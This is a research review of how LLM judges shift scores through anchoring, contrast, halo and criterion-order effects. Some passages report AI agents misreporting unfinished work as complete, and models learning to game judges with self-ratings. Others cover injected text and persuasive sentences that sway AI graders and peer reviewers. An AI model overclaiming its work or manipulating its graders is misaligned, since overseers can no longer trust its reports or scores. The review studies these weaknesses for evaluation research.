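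So a long run of extreme verdicts probably pulls the next one toward it. The model would rarely write 24 identical extreme verdicts by itself, though, and Xie and Alanwar base none of their conclusions on these edits. A milder edit, which lowered each earlier verdict by one level, changed 54% of Granite's decisions on science answers, again more than contrast alone can explain. In most other cases, the results of the milder edits are compatible with a shift either toward the earlier verdicts or away from them. If earlier scores also pull relevance labels toward them, the contrast in the relevance experiment must have come from the documents' texts and outweighed that pull.

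### Screening studies for a review

*Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews* (Hida, Ribeiro and Hida, 2026) provides more evidence on the direction of the effect. A systematic review summarises all the relevant research on a question, and reviewers first decide from titles and abstracts which studies to include. The researchers had Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-5-mini make these decisions for five software-engineering reviews, with either one or 20 studies per prompt.

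Depending on the review, batching changed between 5.6% and 26.7% of Llama's decisions and between 1.3% and 14.0% of GPT-5-mini's. The table shows the net change, in percentage points, in the share of studies each model included.

| Relevant studies in the review | Llama-3.3-70B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| 2.9% | +7.8 | −0.7 |
| 3.5% | +4.3 | +0.6 |
| 10.5% | +3.5 | −0.3 |
| 17.4% | +10.5 | +6.0 |
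| 53.0% | −25.3 | −11.0 |

Llama included more studies when most of the batch was irrelevant and far fewer when about half of it was relevant. Contrast would produce this pattern, but so would a tendency to include a moderate share of every batch, and Hida and colleagues suggest the latter. The drop also depends on a single review, which differed from the others in topic and criteria as well as in its share of relevant studies.

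An overall score can hide changes in individual decisions. In the review where 3.5% of studies were relevant, batching raised Llama's F2 score from 0.37 to 0.46, even though it corrected 29 decisions and made 85 correct ones wrong. F2 combines precision, the share of included studies that are relevant, with recall, the share of relevant studies that are included, and gives recall more weight. All 29 corrections were relevant studies that Llama had previously excluded, while only 13 of the new errors were relevant studies that it now excluded. The score rose because Llama included a net 16 more of the 71 relevant studies. The other 72 new errors were irrelevant studies that it now included.

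Hida and colleagues also tried telling the models the true share of relevant studies. When Llama judged studies in batches, this changed none of its 6,642 decisions, which they take as a sign that the information had no influence. But in Xie and Alanwar's experiment, hardware noise alone changed 0.5% to 2.1% of decisions on the harder tasks, so a result of exactly zero could also mean that both conditions received the same prompt.

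### Earlier turns in one conversation

A developer can submit items one after another in the same conversation instead of putting them all into one prompt. Each new item then follows the earlier items and the model's answers to them.

*AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested this with 12 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. The models answered yes-or-no questions about 63 test items, such as whether a piece of code is ready for production, whether a comment is appropriate, and whether a meal is healthy. Each item appeared both in a fresh conversation and after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier questions and answers. The earlier answers were 90% "no", 90% "yes", or balanced between the two. Each combination ran ten times.

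The most common answer after a history differed from the most common answer in a fresh conversation in 15.3% of the 8,387 combinations of model, item and history. The rate was 29.3% for code, 10.9% for comments and 6.4% for meals. Some of these differences are due to chance, and Temkit did not measure how often the most common answer would differ between two sets of ten fresh conversations. The share due to chance is probably small, because answers to the same item in fresh conversations agreed 96.9% of the time on average.

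The average shift was about as large after five turns as after fifty. For two of the models, five one-sided turns had the same effect wherever they came in a fifty-turn conversation. A history of unrelated factual questions, such as the capital of France, had a much smaller effect than a balanced history of judgments. For GPT-4.1 Nano, the bias score was −0.05 with the factual questions and −0.30 with the judgments. So most of the effect comes from the earlier judgments, not the length of the conversation.

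The direction of the shift is unclear because the paper contradicts itself. Temkit defines the bias score as the change in the share of answers that match the history, so a positive score means assimilation. For balanced histories, the score is the change in the share of "no" answers. The average scores were −0.113 after mostly "no" answers, −0.101 after balanced ones, and +0.053 after mostly "yes" answers. Under this definition, the models answered "yes" more often after all three histories, and the increase was largest after mostly "no" answers, which would be contrast. But the paper's discussion treats −0.113 as a push toward "no". If the score were instead the change in the share of "yes" answers in every condition, that reading would be right and the results would show assimilation.

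A smaller experiment supports the definition. On the code questions, Temkit recorded the probability that GPT-4.1 Nano and Llama-3.2-3B would begin their answers with "Yes". It started at 0.13 and 0.14 and rose after both kinds of one-sided history. However, a model in a fresh conversation may not begin with "yes" or "no" at all. A history of yes-or-no answers could teach it that format and raise the probability of "Yes" without making its verdicts more favourable.

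Temkit also had three models judge all 21 items for each kind of question in one conversation, with the good items first, the borderline ones next and the bad ones last. The share of "no" answers rose from 0.07 to 1.0, which the paper presents as drift caused by the models' own answers. But a judge that didn't drift would also say "no" more often as the items got worse, and the share reached 1.0 just as the clearly bad items began.

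### Fifty graduate reports

*Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined how earlier turns affect grading, using reports on research papers from a graduate software-engineering class. Teaching assistants had already graded the reports. The researchers had Grok-4.1-Fast give letter grades to the first 50 under three conditions. In one, it graded each report alone. In the other two, it graded the reports one after another with the whole history in the prompt, in either ascending or descending order of filename. They ran each condition three times and averaged the grades.

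Grok's grades with history differed significantly from its grades without it (p < 0.001 for both orders), but the two orders did not differ significantly (p = 0.151). The test detects a consistent shift up or down, so the history probably made Grok either stricter or more lenient, but Zhou and colleagues don't report which.

The history also changed how the reports ranked against one another. The researchers measured this with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when two sets of grades preserve the same relative differences between reports. Compared with grading each report alone, it was 0.374 for the ascending order and 0.511 for the descending order. In an earlier test without history, on all 180 reports, the correlation between single runs of Grok was at least 0.67. Averaging three runs should raise agreement, so random variation alone is unlikely to explain the lower values, though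 the first 50 reports may also have been harder to tell apart.

The evidence that history made the grades worse is much weaker. Zhou and colleagues measured what share of the reports that teaching assistants had graded B or lower were also in the bottom 20% of Grok's ranking. The share was 41.67% for grading alone, 33.33% for the ascending order and 25.00% for the descending order. These percentages look like 5, 4 and 3 reports out of 12, so the best and worst conditions differ by two reports. A random ranking would put two or three of the 12 in the bottom 20%.

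When the researchers used the bottom 40% instead, grading alone and the descending order tied at 50.00%, and the ascending order stayed at 33.33%. In the test on all 180 reports, Grok's three runs without history found only 24.14% to 31.03% of the low-graded reports in the bottom 20%, about the same as the descending order on the smaller sample. The human grades are also an uncertain standard, since five assistants each used their own judgment. The study gives teachers a good reason to start a new session for each report if they want consistent grades, but it does not show that those grades will be closer to a human marker's.

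## Several criteria scored in one response

Grading each report in a new session keeps one student's grade from affecting another's, but scores within a single response can also influence one another. In *A Multi-Instance LLM Framework for Rating the Quality of Surgical Feedback* (2026), the developers sent each piece of transcribed feedback to GPT-4o in a separate call so that the pieces could not influence one another, but they asked for scores on all six criteria in each call.

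The main reason to score several criteria in one response is cost. Scoring a news summary on four criteria in four calls means paying for the model to read the article four times. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) note in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* that the total cost grows far less than the number of calls does. But separate calls can still be impractical for long documents or many labels.

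A model that writes several scores predicts each one from the text x and the scores it has already written:

P(s₁, s₂, s₃, s₄ | x) = P(s₁ | x) · P(s₂ | x, s₁) · P(s₃ | x, s₁, s₂) · P(s₄ | x, s₁, s₂, s₃)

With separate calls, every factor would be P(sₖ | x). Although bad writing often has several faults, a low coherence score gives the model no new information about fluency, because the model derived that score from the same text. At best, the score is a useful intermediate step.

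### GPT-4 on news summaries

Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, gave an early measurement of this effect. They used SummEval, a set of 100 news articles with 16 machine-written summaries each, which experts had rated on four criteria:

- coherence, or how well the sentences work together
- consistency, or whether the facts match the article
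- fluency, or the quality of the individual sentences
- relevance, or the choice of content

The researchers asked GPT-4 for all four scores in one response, in that order, on a scale from 1 to 10. GPT-4's coherence and consistency scores had a correlation of 0.979, so the second could be predicted closely from the first. The experts' scores for the same two criteria had a correlation of 0.315.

Part of this gap comes from the human scores. The experts gave most summaries a 4 or 5 out of 5 for consistency, which leaves little variation to correlate. They also disagreed with one another, and that noise lowers the correlation. The usual correction for noise divides the correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. With the paper's agreement figures (0.559 for coherence and 0.899 for consistency) as the reliabilities, this raises the human correlation only to about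 0.44.

In a second test, Stureborg and colleagues moved coherence to different places in the list and used Kendall's τ, another rank correlation, to measure how well GPT-3.5's coherence scores agreed with the experts'. Agreement was 0.400 when coherence came first, 0.391 second, 0.359 third and 0.368 fourth. They conclude that the earlier scores influenced the later ones.

That is weak evidence, because the differences are small, the paper gives no confidence intervals for them, and the lowest value is in third place, not last. In another of the paper's experiments, GPT-3.5 reached only 0.346 on coherence, below all four of these results, so other changes in the set-up matter at least as much as the order. A drop in agreement also doesn't show that the scores moved toward the earlier ones.

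### A written score or one impression

The high correlation could also come from the halo effect, in which an overall impression influences the scores for separate qualities. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) traces the idea to Thorndike's 1920 work on human judgment. If GPT-4's four scores for each summary all reflected one overall impression, they would correlate strongly even if the first score had no effect on the later ones.

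Two controls could separate these explanations. One is to score each criterion in a separate call, so that no earlier score is in view. The other is to keep the single response but edit the first score, for example by changing a coherence score of 8 to 3 before the model continues. Each explanation predicts a different result:

| Cause of the high correlation | Correlation with separate calls | Later scores after an edit to the first |
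|---|---|---|
| The written score pulls the next one | Falls | Follow the edit |
| One overall impression | Stays high | Barely change |
| Good summaries really are good on both criteria | Stays high | Barely change |

Telling the last two rows apart requires human scores. The edit is a more precise control than separate calls, which also remove the other criteria from the prompt.

Stureborg and colleagues did not edit any scores. They collected scores from one-criterion prompts but reported only how well these agreed with scores from the four-criterion prompt. Averaged over the criteria, the agreement (Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement) was 0.513, compared with 0.587 between repeated runs of GPT-4. They didn't report the correlation between coherence and consistency in the one-criterion scores, which would have served as a control. The paper recommends asking for one criterion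 at a time, but its final test on new data involved only one criterion, so the test could not check that advice.

A rough calculation suggests that the written score is unlikely to be the whole cause. Let j₁ and j₂ be the scores that the model would give with no earlier score in view, and suppose the second written score is a weighted average:

s₁ = j₁ and s₂ = (1 − w)j₂ + w·s₁

If j₁ and j₂ have equal spread and correlation ρ, the written scores have the correlation

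(w + (1 − w)ρ) / √((1 − w)² + w² + 2w(1 − w)ρ)

If ρ is 0.315, as it was for the experts, the correlation reaches 0.979 only when w is about 0.81, which means the first score has about four-fifths of the weight in the second. In Kapetanovic and colleagues' tests, an extra point of prior score raised GPT-4.1's new score by at most about half a point. A model may give more weight to a score it has just written, but the more likely explanation is that GPT-4's impressions of the two criteria were already much more strongly correlated than the experts' were.

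*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports a test on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark of chatbot answers to health questions. The researchers reversed the meaning of the grading criterion and kept the answer the same, so a judge that followed the criterion would have reversed its verdict every time. The judge they tested did so in 16.8% of cases for answers written by Gemma and 32.2% for answers written by LLaMA. A small model, Mistral-7B, wrote the reversed criteria, and some may have been poor opposites. Still, a judge that reacts this little to the criterion is likely to give similar scores for different criteria, whether it scores them in one call or several.

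### Separate calls for essay criteria

No one seems to have published an experiment editing the first criterion's score and measuring the effect on the next, as Xie and Alanwar did with verdicts on other items in a batch. But in *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had six inexpensive judges, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 4 Maverick, score 125 Portuguese essays written as practice for Brazil's national secondary-school exam. The judges scored the exam rubric's five competencies once in a joint response and once in separate calls.

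Good essays tend to do well on every competency, so a plain correlation between scores would overstate the halo. Sunkavalli first fitted a statistical model that estimates how good each essay is, how strict each judge is and how hard each competency is. He then measured how strongly a judge's remaining errors on the five competencies rose and fell together, where 0 means they were unrelated.

The median value fell from 0.31 with one response to 0.16 with separate calls, with drops in five of the six judges. So joint scoring accounts for a good part of the halo in these judges, but some remains when there is no earlier score to copy. The test was exploratory, and separate calls also change the prompt, so it can't show how much of the drop came from removing the written scores.

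It is also unclear whether judges have a stronger halo effect than people do. Sunkavalli's first comparison suggested that they might, but the judges scored the Brazilian essays while the human raters scored American ones. He then had 11 judges score those American essays on the same traits the human raters had scored.

| Essay set | Judges, median halo | Judges, range | Two trained human raters |
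|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP set 7 | 0.19 | 0.07 to 0.36 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| ASAP set 8 | 0.37 | 0.27 to 0.58 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

On both sets, no judge had a stronger halo than the more halo-prone human rater. Sunkavalli still regards the question as open, because the halo values depend heavily on how the statistical model is fitted. When he fitted the model to the human raters' scores alone, the same raters had values between 0.00 and 0.26.

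The plain correlations are the most useful figures for newer models. On the Brazilian essays, the average correlation between two competencies ranged from 0.48 to 0.79, depending on the judge, compared with 0.64 for the human scores. None of the 12 judges came close to GPT-4's 0.979, although that figure comes from grading summaries, which is a different task. Halo values did not improve steadily from one model version to the next. They fell from 0.38 for Llama 3.3 70B to 0.16 for Llama 4 Maverick, but rose from 0.25 for Amazon's Nova Lite to 0.49 for its successor, Nova 2 Lite. Claude Sonnet 4, 4.5 and 4.6 were between 0.15 and 0.20.

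### The order of the criteria

The order effect has held up better than the near-perfect correlation. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa et al., 2026) tested the order effect on six open models, two each from the GPT-OSS, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 3 families. The models scored 400 SummEval summaries on four criteria and 96 short stories on six, giving whole numbers from 1 to 5 with no explanation. The researchers rotated the criteria so that each one appeared equally often in every position.

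A criterion's position significantly affected its score in 58 of 60 combinations of judge and criterion. The gap between a criterion's average scores in its highest-scoring and lowest-scoring positions averaged 0.21 to 0.53 points, depending on the judge and dataset. The largest single gap was 0.80 points, for Qwen3.5-9B on the summaries. Comparing the highest and lowest of several averages exaggerates the gaps a little, but chance would not produce 58 significant results.

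In half of the 12 combinations of judge and dataset, scores averaged over different orders agreed better with human ratings than the same number of scores averaged in one fixed order. The largest gain was for GPT-OSS-20B on the stories, where the correlation rose from 0.201 to 0.290. Random orders worked about as well as balanced ones.

These results don't identify the cause either, because moving a criterion changes both which scores come before it and its place in the instructions. Correlations between criteria in the same data could provide a better test. If each written score influences the next, two criteria should correlate more strongly when one directly follows the other than when they are far apart. If the scores all reflect a single overall impression, the distance should not matter. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues did not report these correlations.

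### When earlier scores help

Some essay-scoring systems deliberately make each score depend on the earlier ones. *Autoregressive Score Generation for Multi-trait Essay Scoring* (2024) trained a small language model, T5, on human scores to write an essay's trait scores one after another. The model did better when the general traits came late in the sequence rather than first, which the paper attributes to human markers often basing a broad judgment on narrower ones. *Trait-Aware Policy Optimization for Autoregressive Multi-Trait Essay Scoring* (2026) also trains its model to write all the trait scores in one fixed order.

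A model trained on thousands of human-marked essays can learn how closely human marks for grammar and organisation are related, and weight the grammar mark accordingly when it scores organisation. A judge given only a prompt has had no such training on the rubric, so it may give the earlier mark far too much weight.

For prompted models, *Unleashing Large Language Models' Proficiency in Zero-shot Essay Scoring* (2024) argued that scoring a whole essay in one response may overload the model, and divided the task by trait. But models agreed less with human markers on traits than on overall marks in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026), which tested five open models on three essay collections. The highest quadratic weighted kappa was 0.601 for a single overall mark, 0.414 for three traits and 0.321 for six. The collections also differ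 in their writers and scales, so the number of traits may not be the reason for the lower agreement.

The models in that study were especially harsh on grammar and conventions. This doesn't rule out a halo, in which one overall impression shapes every score, because a judge can mark grammar a point lower than content on every essay and still rank the essays identically on both.

### Whether separate calls agree better with people

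A common reason to score each criterion in a separate call is to keep the score on one criterion from influencing the others (the halo effect). *Autorubric* (2026), an open-source grading framework, uses separate calls for this reason. The evidence that separate calls make verdicts more accurate is mixed.

The largest direct comparison is *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026). Twelve judges, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. For each criterion, a judge chose the better response or called a tie. The researchers measured agreement with human verdicts by macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and gives equal weight to wins for the first response, wins for the second, and ties.

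Using a separate call for each criterion barely changed the average macro-F1 when the judges gave only verdicts, lowering it by 0.2 points. When the judges had to explain each verdict before giving it, separate calls lowered the average by 3.0 points, and every judge did worse. The explanations were about twice as long in separate calls, but longer explanations did not bring the verdicts closer to the human ones.

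The design may have favoured joint calls, because Mikhailov and colleagues chose each language's prompt by its results in joint calls and then adapted it for separate ones. Verdicts on pairs may also behave differently from absolute scores.

Rao and Callison-Burch ran three newer judges (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) both ways on samples from seven benchmarks. Their main conclusions, about whether cheaper classifiers can replace such judges, were the same either way. They did not set out to measure halo.

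Agreement with people is also a poor test for a halo effect if the human scores contain one. In *PRIMEAPE*, the same annotator judged a pair on all five criteria, and only 225 pairs (10.2%) had one response preferred on one criterion and the other response preferred on another. Some of that uniformity is probably real, because many pairs tied on safety and truthfulness. But if the annotators' overall impressions also influenced their verdicts, a judge with the same tendency would agree with them more often, and scoring each criterion in a separate call could lower the judge's measured accuracy by removing that tendency.

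## Numbers and ratings stated inside the graded answer

A judge that scores several criteria in one response can see the scores it has already written, but it can also see scores and other numbers in the answer itself. A student might end an essay by giving it nine marks out of ten. A coding agent, which is a language model that edits software on its own, might report that all 48 tests passed. An answer might claim that 90% of people agree with it. A number can also be unrelated to the answer's quality, as when a pupil writes about scoring 3 out of 10 on a spelling test.

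The grading system supplies a prior score, but the author of an answer chooses the self-rating, and an author who wants a high mark will choose a high number regardless of the answer's quality. Every regraded answer has a prior score, whereas only some authors rate their own work. If self-ratings affect the judge, they can change the ranking of answers as well as the average mark, and a model trained on the judge's scores could learn to include self-ratings in its answers.

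### Three reasons for a higher score

Suppose an answer earns a 5 as it stands and a 7 after its author adds a line claiming nine marks out of ten. The judge may have anchored on the 9. It may have believed the claim and counted it as evidence that the answer is good. Or it may have read the line as an instruction to give a high mark and obeyed it. Each explanation predicts a different pattern across other added sentences:

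| Sentence added to the answer | Anchoring on the number | Believing the claim | Obeying an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The author awards the answer a high mark | Score rises | Score rises | No change |
| The author awards the answer a low mark | Score falls | Score falls | No change |
| The same high number, with no bearing on quality | Score rises | No change | No change |
| A claim of high quality with no number | No change | Score rises | No change |
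| A request for a high mark with no number | No change | No change | Score rises |

Believing a claim is not always a mistake. How far it should move the judge depends on how often authors of bad work make the same claim:

odds of success after the claim = odds before × P(claim | success) / P(claim | failure)

Suppose agents report success after 95% of successful runs and 80% of failed ones, and a judge thinks a piece of code has a 50% chance of working. A report of success multiplies the odds that the code works by about 1.19, which raises the probability to 54%.

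Agents' real reports on their own work may also deserve little weight. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) tested agents on tasks that required them to read a set of files. The agents left at least one required file unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of these incomplete runs ended in a misleading report, which either claimed a complete review or did not mention the unread files.

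### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have varied only a self-assigned grade in an otherwise identical answer. Studies of stated confidence, claims in AI peer review and numbers in judge prompts come close, but each changes something else. For example, *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026) gave models a number and had them count the language errors in short passages. The number came from the prompt, not from the passage's author, and the metric rewarded that same count, so a model could score well by repeating it.

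*Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) has a suitable design for a different question. The researchers changed only the statement in a paper about its authors' use of AI, and had six AI reviewers fill in a conference review form for each version. The same method would work for self-ratings. Researchers would take answers of varying quality, add one sentence in which the author awards a mark between 0 and 10, and draw the mark at random. If k is the stated mark and aᵢ is the judge's average score for answer i without the sentence, a simple model of the result is

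score(i, k) = aᵢ + γ + β(k − 5)

Here γ is the effect of adding the sentence when it states a middling mark of 5, and β is the effect of each extra point in the stated mark. Kapetanovic and colleagues could not separate the two effects in their prior-score experiment.

A positive β could come from either anchoring or belief in the stated rating. To separate the two, a second set of sentences would contain the same numbers without any claim about quality, such as an exam room number. The slope for those sentences would measure anchoring, and the difference between the two slopes would roughly measure belief. The test should also include low self-ratings, since a judge might give more weight to an admission of weak work than to a boast. A high self-rating might even lower the score if the judge penalizes the author for it, which would be a contrast effect.

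### What percentage of people agree

The oldest related evidence concerns the bandwagon effect, a tendency to favour whatever other people are said to favour. In *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023) told judges that a certain percentage of people preferred one of two models, then asked which model's response was better. When they changed the percentage to 0% in a follow-up, most judges' choices changed greatly, but those of GPT-4 and Vicuna, a small open model, did not. The researchers suggest that Vicuna responded to the phrase about people's beliefs and ignored the number.

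Changing the percentage to 0% also turns an endorsement into a rejection, so a judge would change its choice whether it believed the statement or anchored on the number. When the researchers used random percentages between 50% and 85%, most judges still showed the bias. That result doesn't show whether 85% had more effect than 50%, a figure that would mean only that opinion was evenly split.

In 2024, Ye and colleagues used a similar statement with a blank for the percentage. Their prompt warned the judge about the order, length and authorship of the answers but not about other people's opinions. In both studies the statement was outside the graded answers, so it came from whoever wrote the prompt.

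Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Trick the Grader?*, put such statements inside the answer. They had GPT-4o write incorrect solutions to up to 100 maths problems from each of six benchmarks, and people checked that the reasoning was coherent enough to follow. Judge models scored each solution from 0 to 5, with and without an added persuasive sentence. One of the seven kinds of sentence claimed that a large percentage of people agreed with the solution.

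The majority claim had little effect. The researchers tested four of the 14 judges on each of six benchmarks, and the claim raised the average score in 11 of those 24 cases, about what chance would produce if it had no effect. The average rise in those 11 cases was 1.41%, or roughly 0.05 points on a score of 3.5, and that average leaves out the cases where the score fell. The claim raised the scores of Qwen2.5-14B on five benchmarks, but those of the larger Qwen2.5-72B on only two.

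Appeals to the judge's own earlier verdicts had a clearer effect, raising scores in 22 of 24 cases by an average of 3.55%. These appeals resemble a claimed prior score, except that the answer's author supplies them and they need not contain a number. Hwang and colleagues report that warnings in the prompt only partly reduced the influence of persuasive sentences. However, they compared solutions with and without a persuasive sentence, so their results don't show whether a larger stated percentage would have had more influence than a smaller one. Every solution was also wrong, so it is unclear whether the same sentences would raise the scores of good work.

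*Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that false majority claims had a larger effect on choices between two answers. When the researchers inserted statements that most people favoured the wrong answer, GPT-4o's accuracy fell on all four sets of human preferences, from 76% to 65%, 72% to 65%, 79% to 72% and 65% to 61%. The correct answer in these sets is the one that people preferred, so a true statement about what most people prefer would be excellent evidence, and GPT-4o's mistake may have been to trust a false one.

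Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, were also vulnerable. The paper is inconsistent about how they compare with ordinary models. One passage describes them as more easily swayed by majority opinion, while another describes them as about equal on preferences and better on factual questions. Their written reasoning often began with an independent assessment, then considered the majority claim and changed to agree with it. This pattern fits believing the majority better than anchoring on its answer, provided the written reasoning reflects how the model reached its verdict.

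### Labels and explanations

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) tests whether irrelevant cues influence a judge's explanations as well as its verdicts. It defines rationalization bias as giving an explanation that sounds plausible but cites features that did not drive the judge's decision. The cues were labels and changes in style, not numbers.

In most experiments, one language model wrote two paraphrased summaries of the same document, and five open judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters chose the better one or called a tie. The researchers first showed the judges no labels. They then added labels saying that a language model had written summary 1 and that an older program that picks out sentences had written summary 2. They also swapped the labels, and in another condition replaced them with credible-looking badges that carried no information. The table shows how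 often each judge chose summary 1 in 1,000 comparisons when it gave a verdict directly.

| Judge | No labels | Labels | Swapped labels | Uninformative badges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 540 | 1,000 | 800 | 960 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 470 | 860 | 760 | 680 |
| Mistral-7B | 550 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 460 | 750 | 750 | 230 |
| Zephyr-7B | 510 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 920 |

The judges never called a tie, although the prompt allowed it. Two people who checked 100 of the pairs called ties on 94 and 92 of them.

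Labels clearly changed the verdicts, but the judges can't simply have preferred whichever summary carried the language-model label. Swapping the labels would then have moved their choices to summary 2, yet three of the five chose summary 1 exactly as often as before. The paper's main text treats this result as almost no anchoring, while its appendix describes the same counts as strong anchoring on misleading labels. The presence of labels may have mattered more than their content, much as the metadata block lowered some scores whatever number it contained. An error in matching labels to counts is also possible, because the researchers say they randomised the order of the summaries, which leaves no obvious reason for the judges to favour summary 1.

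In *The Silent Judge* (2025), GPT-4o chose the first of two stories 78% of the time when the labels attributed it to a human and the second to a language model, and 62% of the time when the labels were swapped. For short explanations the gap was only 4 points, 45% against 41%. The shift for stories shows that a claim about a text's source can change a judge's choice even though it contains no number.

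For cases where swapped labels left the verdict unchanged, Tapwal and colleagues also compared the explanation with a description of each label. Mistral-7B's explanations matched the label's direction about 43% of the time and Llama-3.1-8B's 25% to 35%, while the other three judges' explanations matched it 10% of the time or less. This measure is rough because it only shows which description an explanation resembles more.

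In another test, the judges saw swapped labels and were then told the correct ones. They changed 76% to 85% of their direct verdicts. Some of these changes may be due to obedience, since telling a judge that its information was wrong also invites it to reconsider.

In their closest test to a confident author, they rewrote one summary in a more assertive tone without changing its facts. This moved 4% to 11% of direct verdicts toward the rewritten summary. The shift grew to 8–14% when they asked the judge to work through accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before giving its verdict. Step-by-step analysis also increased the effect of a prior score in Kapetanovic and colleagues' test.

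A stricter procedure reduced the shift to between 0% and 2%. The judge first wrote notes on each criterion with quotations as evidence, then scored the summaries from those notes alone, without being able to edit the notes. This procedure produced ties in more than 80% of comparisons, with or without labels. A tie was usually the right answer for these pairs, but a judge that called everything a tie would have looked equally resistant. The researchers also report no confidence intervals or repeated runs.

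### Agents that report success

An agent's account of its own work is the most common practical case, because developers often show the judge the agent's final message along with its solution. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, randomised whether the judge saw that message when reviewing a coding agent's solution, and used the software's tests to determine which solutions worked. Li did not find the predicted effect on how often judges accepted code that failed, and all three p-values were 1.0 after adjustment for multiple comparisons.

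The result gives no sign that these judges believed the reports or anchored on them. But it comes from the agents' messages as written, not from a test of a specific number or claim.

Less reassuringly, *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found that judges of simulated service tasks systematically missed cases where an agent had failed but claimed success. The judges might have missed those failures even without the claim, so this doesn't show that the claim caused the errors. The two results may differ because the judge of a coding agent can read the code, while in a service conversation much of what the judge sees is the agent's own account.

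AI reviewers of scientific papers face the same difficulty, since they usually can't rerun the experiments. *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (2026) reports that rewriting only the abstract, in some versions with exaggerated claims, raised AI ratings. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) also found higher scores for rewritten papers and attributes them to gaming rather than better science. Such rewrites change the style as well as the claims, so these results don't show how much of the increase came from reviewers believing the claims. But AI reviewers seem to check little of what they read. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), they failed to detect errors, gave inflated scores and described figures that the researchers had not provided.

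It is easier to show that a judge obeys instructions in the answer, because an instruction need not make any claim about the work. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) reports that text inserted into papers to influence AI reviewers strongly affected the reviews of every system tested. A judge told to ignore instructions inside the answer could comply and still accept a claim or anchor on a number. Removing the sentence before grading would prevent all three effects, just as leaving out the metadata prevents prior scores from affecting the grade. That would work for a closing line in which a student awards nine marks, but not for the essay about the spelling test, where the number is part of the work.

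## Why scores move toward some anchors and away from others, and when that is an error

The table lists the main cases in which the direction of a shift is at least fairly clear. The last column shows whether only the anchor changed.

| Study and anchor | Score visible to the judge | Direction | Size | Anchor's own effect isolated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kapetanovic and colleagues, random prior score | Yes | Toward, with low anchors only | 0.01 to 0.71 points on a 0–5 scale | No, the block had other fields |
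| Kapetanovic and colleagues, wrong label | Yes | Toward | Matches with the wrong label rose from 11.42% to 18.72% | Partly, the label was random but came in the same block |
| Preiss and Yang, supplied score | Yes | Toward | Correlation of 0.32 with the final score | Yes, but the prompt told the judge to use it |
| Li and colleagues, reference marked 1 to 4 | Yes | Toward, for three of five judges | Not reported | No, text and mark changed together |
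| Ahmad and colleagues, examples mostly marked Yes | Yes | Toward | 19.5 to 29.5 points more acceptances than people gave | No, one set of examples |
| Xie and Alanwar, extreme verdicts written into the output | Yes | Mostly toward | 14% to 62% of decisions changed | Yes, but a judge would rarely write such a run |
| Stureborg and colleagues, score on an earlier criterion | The judge's own | Probably toward | Correlation of 0.979 between two criteria | No |
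| Chen and colleagues, strong or weak documents | The judge's own | Away, for three of four judges | 0.13 to 0.77 points on a 0–3 scale | No, texts and scores changed together |
| *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, previous proposal | The judge's own | Away | 6.4 percentage points, perhaps half of it real | No |

### Scores that pull, items that push

The table suggests that a displayed score pulls the next score toward it and a displayed item pushes the next score away. Every anchor whose score came from outside the judge pulled the next score toward it. Both clear cases of contrast involve items that nobody had scored for the judge.

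Scored reference answers are a problem for the rule because each one is both an item and a score. Three judges moved their scores toward the reference answer's score, but the experiment could not separate the effect of the number from that of the text.

Earlier items don't always shift the scores of later ones. In the shortest relevance batches, GPT-4 scored the target documents significantly lower after strong documents on nine of the ten queries, and the other three judges did so on eight. With twice as many targets, LLaMA2-70B showed no significant difference on seven queries.

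An anchor can pull scores without containing a number. The line calling an answer "carefully revised and professionally refined" raised Llama-3.1-8B's scores on nine benchmarks.

The rule also treats the pull and the push as separate amounts that add up. Xie and Alanwar tested this by swapping neighbours' texts and earlier verdicts between batches. If the two effects added up on any scale, the judge's probability of a positive verdict could not be higher in both natural batches than in both mixed ones, or lower in both. But one of these patterns appeared, with a gap of more than 0.2, in 349 of 3,991 cases, and numerical noise can explain only about 60 of those, or 115 at most. A mismatch between texts and verdicts seems to have its own effect on the judge's verdict, at least in these five small models.

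### The number itself

A number in a prompt might change the output directly, whatever it refers to. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025) tests this on eleven models that were estimating quantities, not grading. For 60 questions, the model first said whether the answer was higher or lower than a given value and then made its own estimate, as in the wheel-of-fortune experiment. For another 40, the prompt included an irrelevant sentence, such as "The slot machine stopped on 114", before a question such as how much a pelican weighs.

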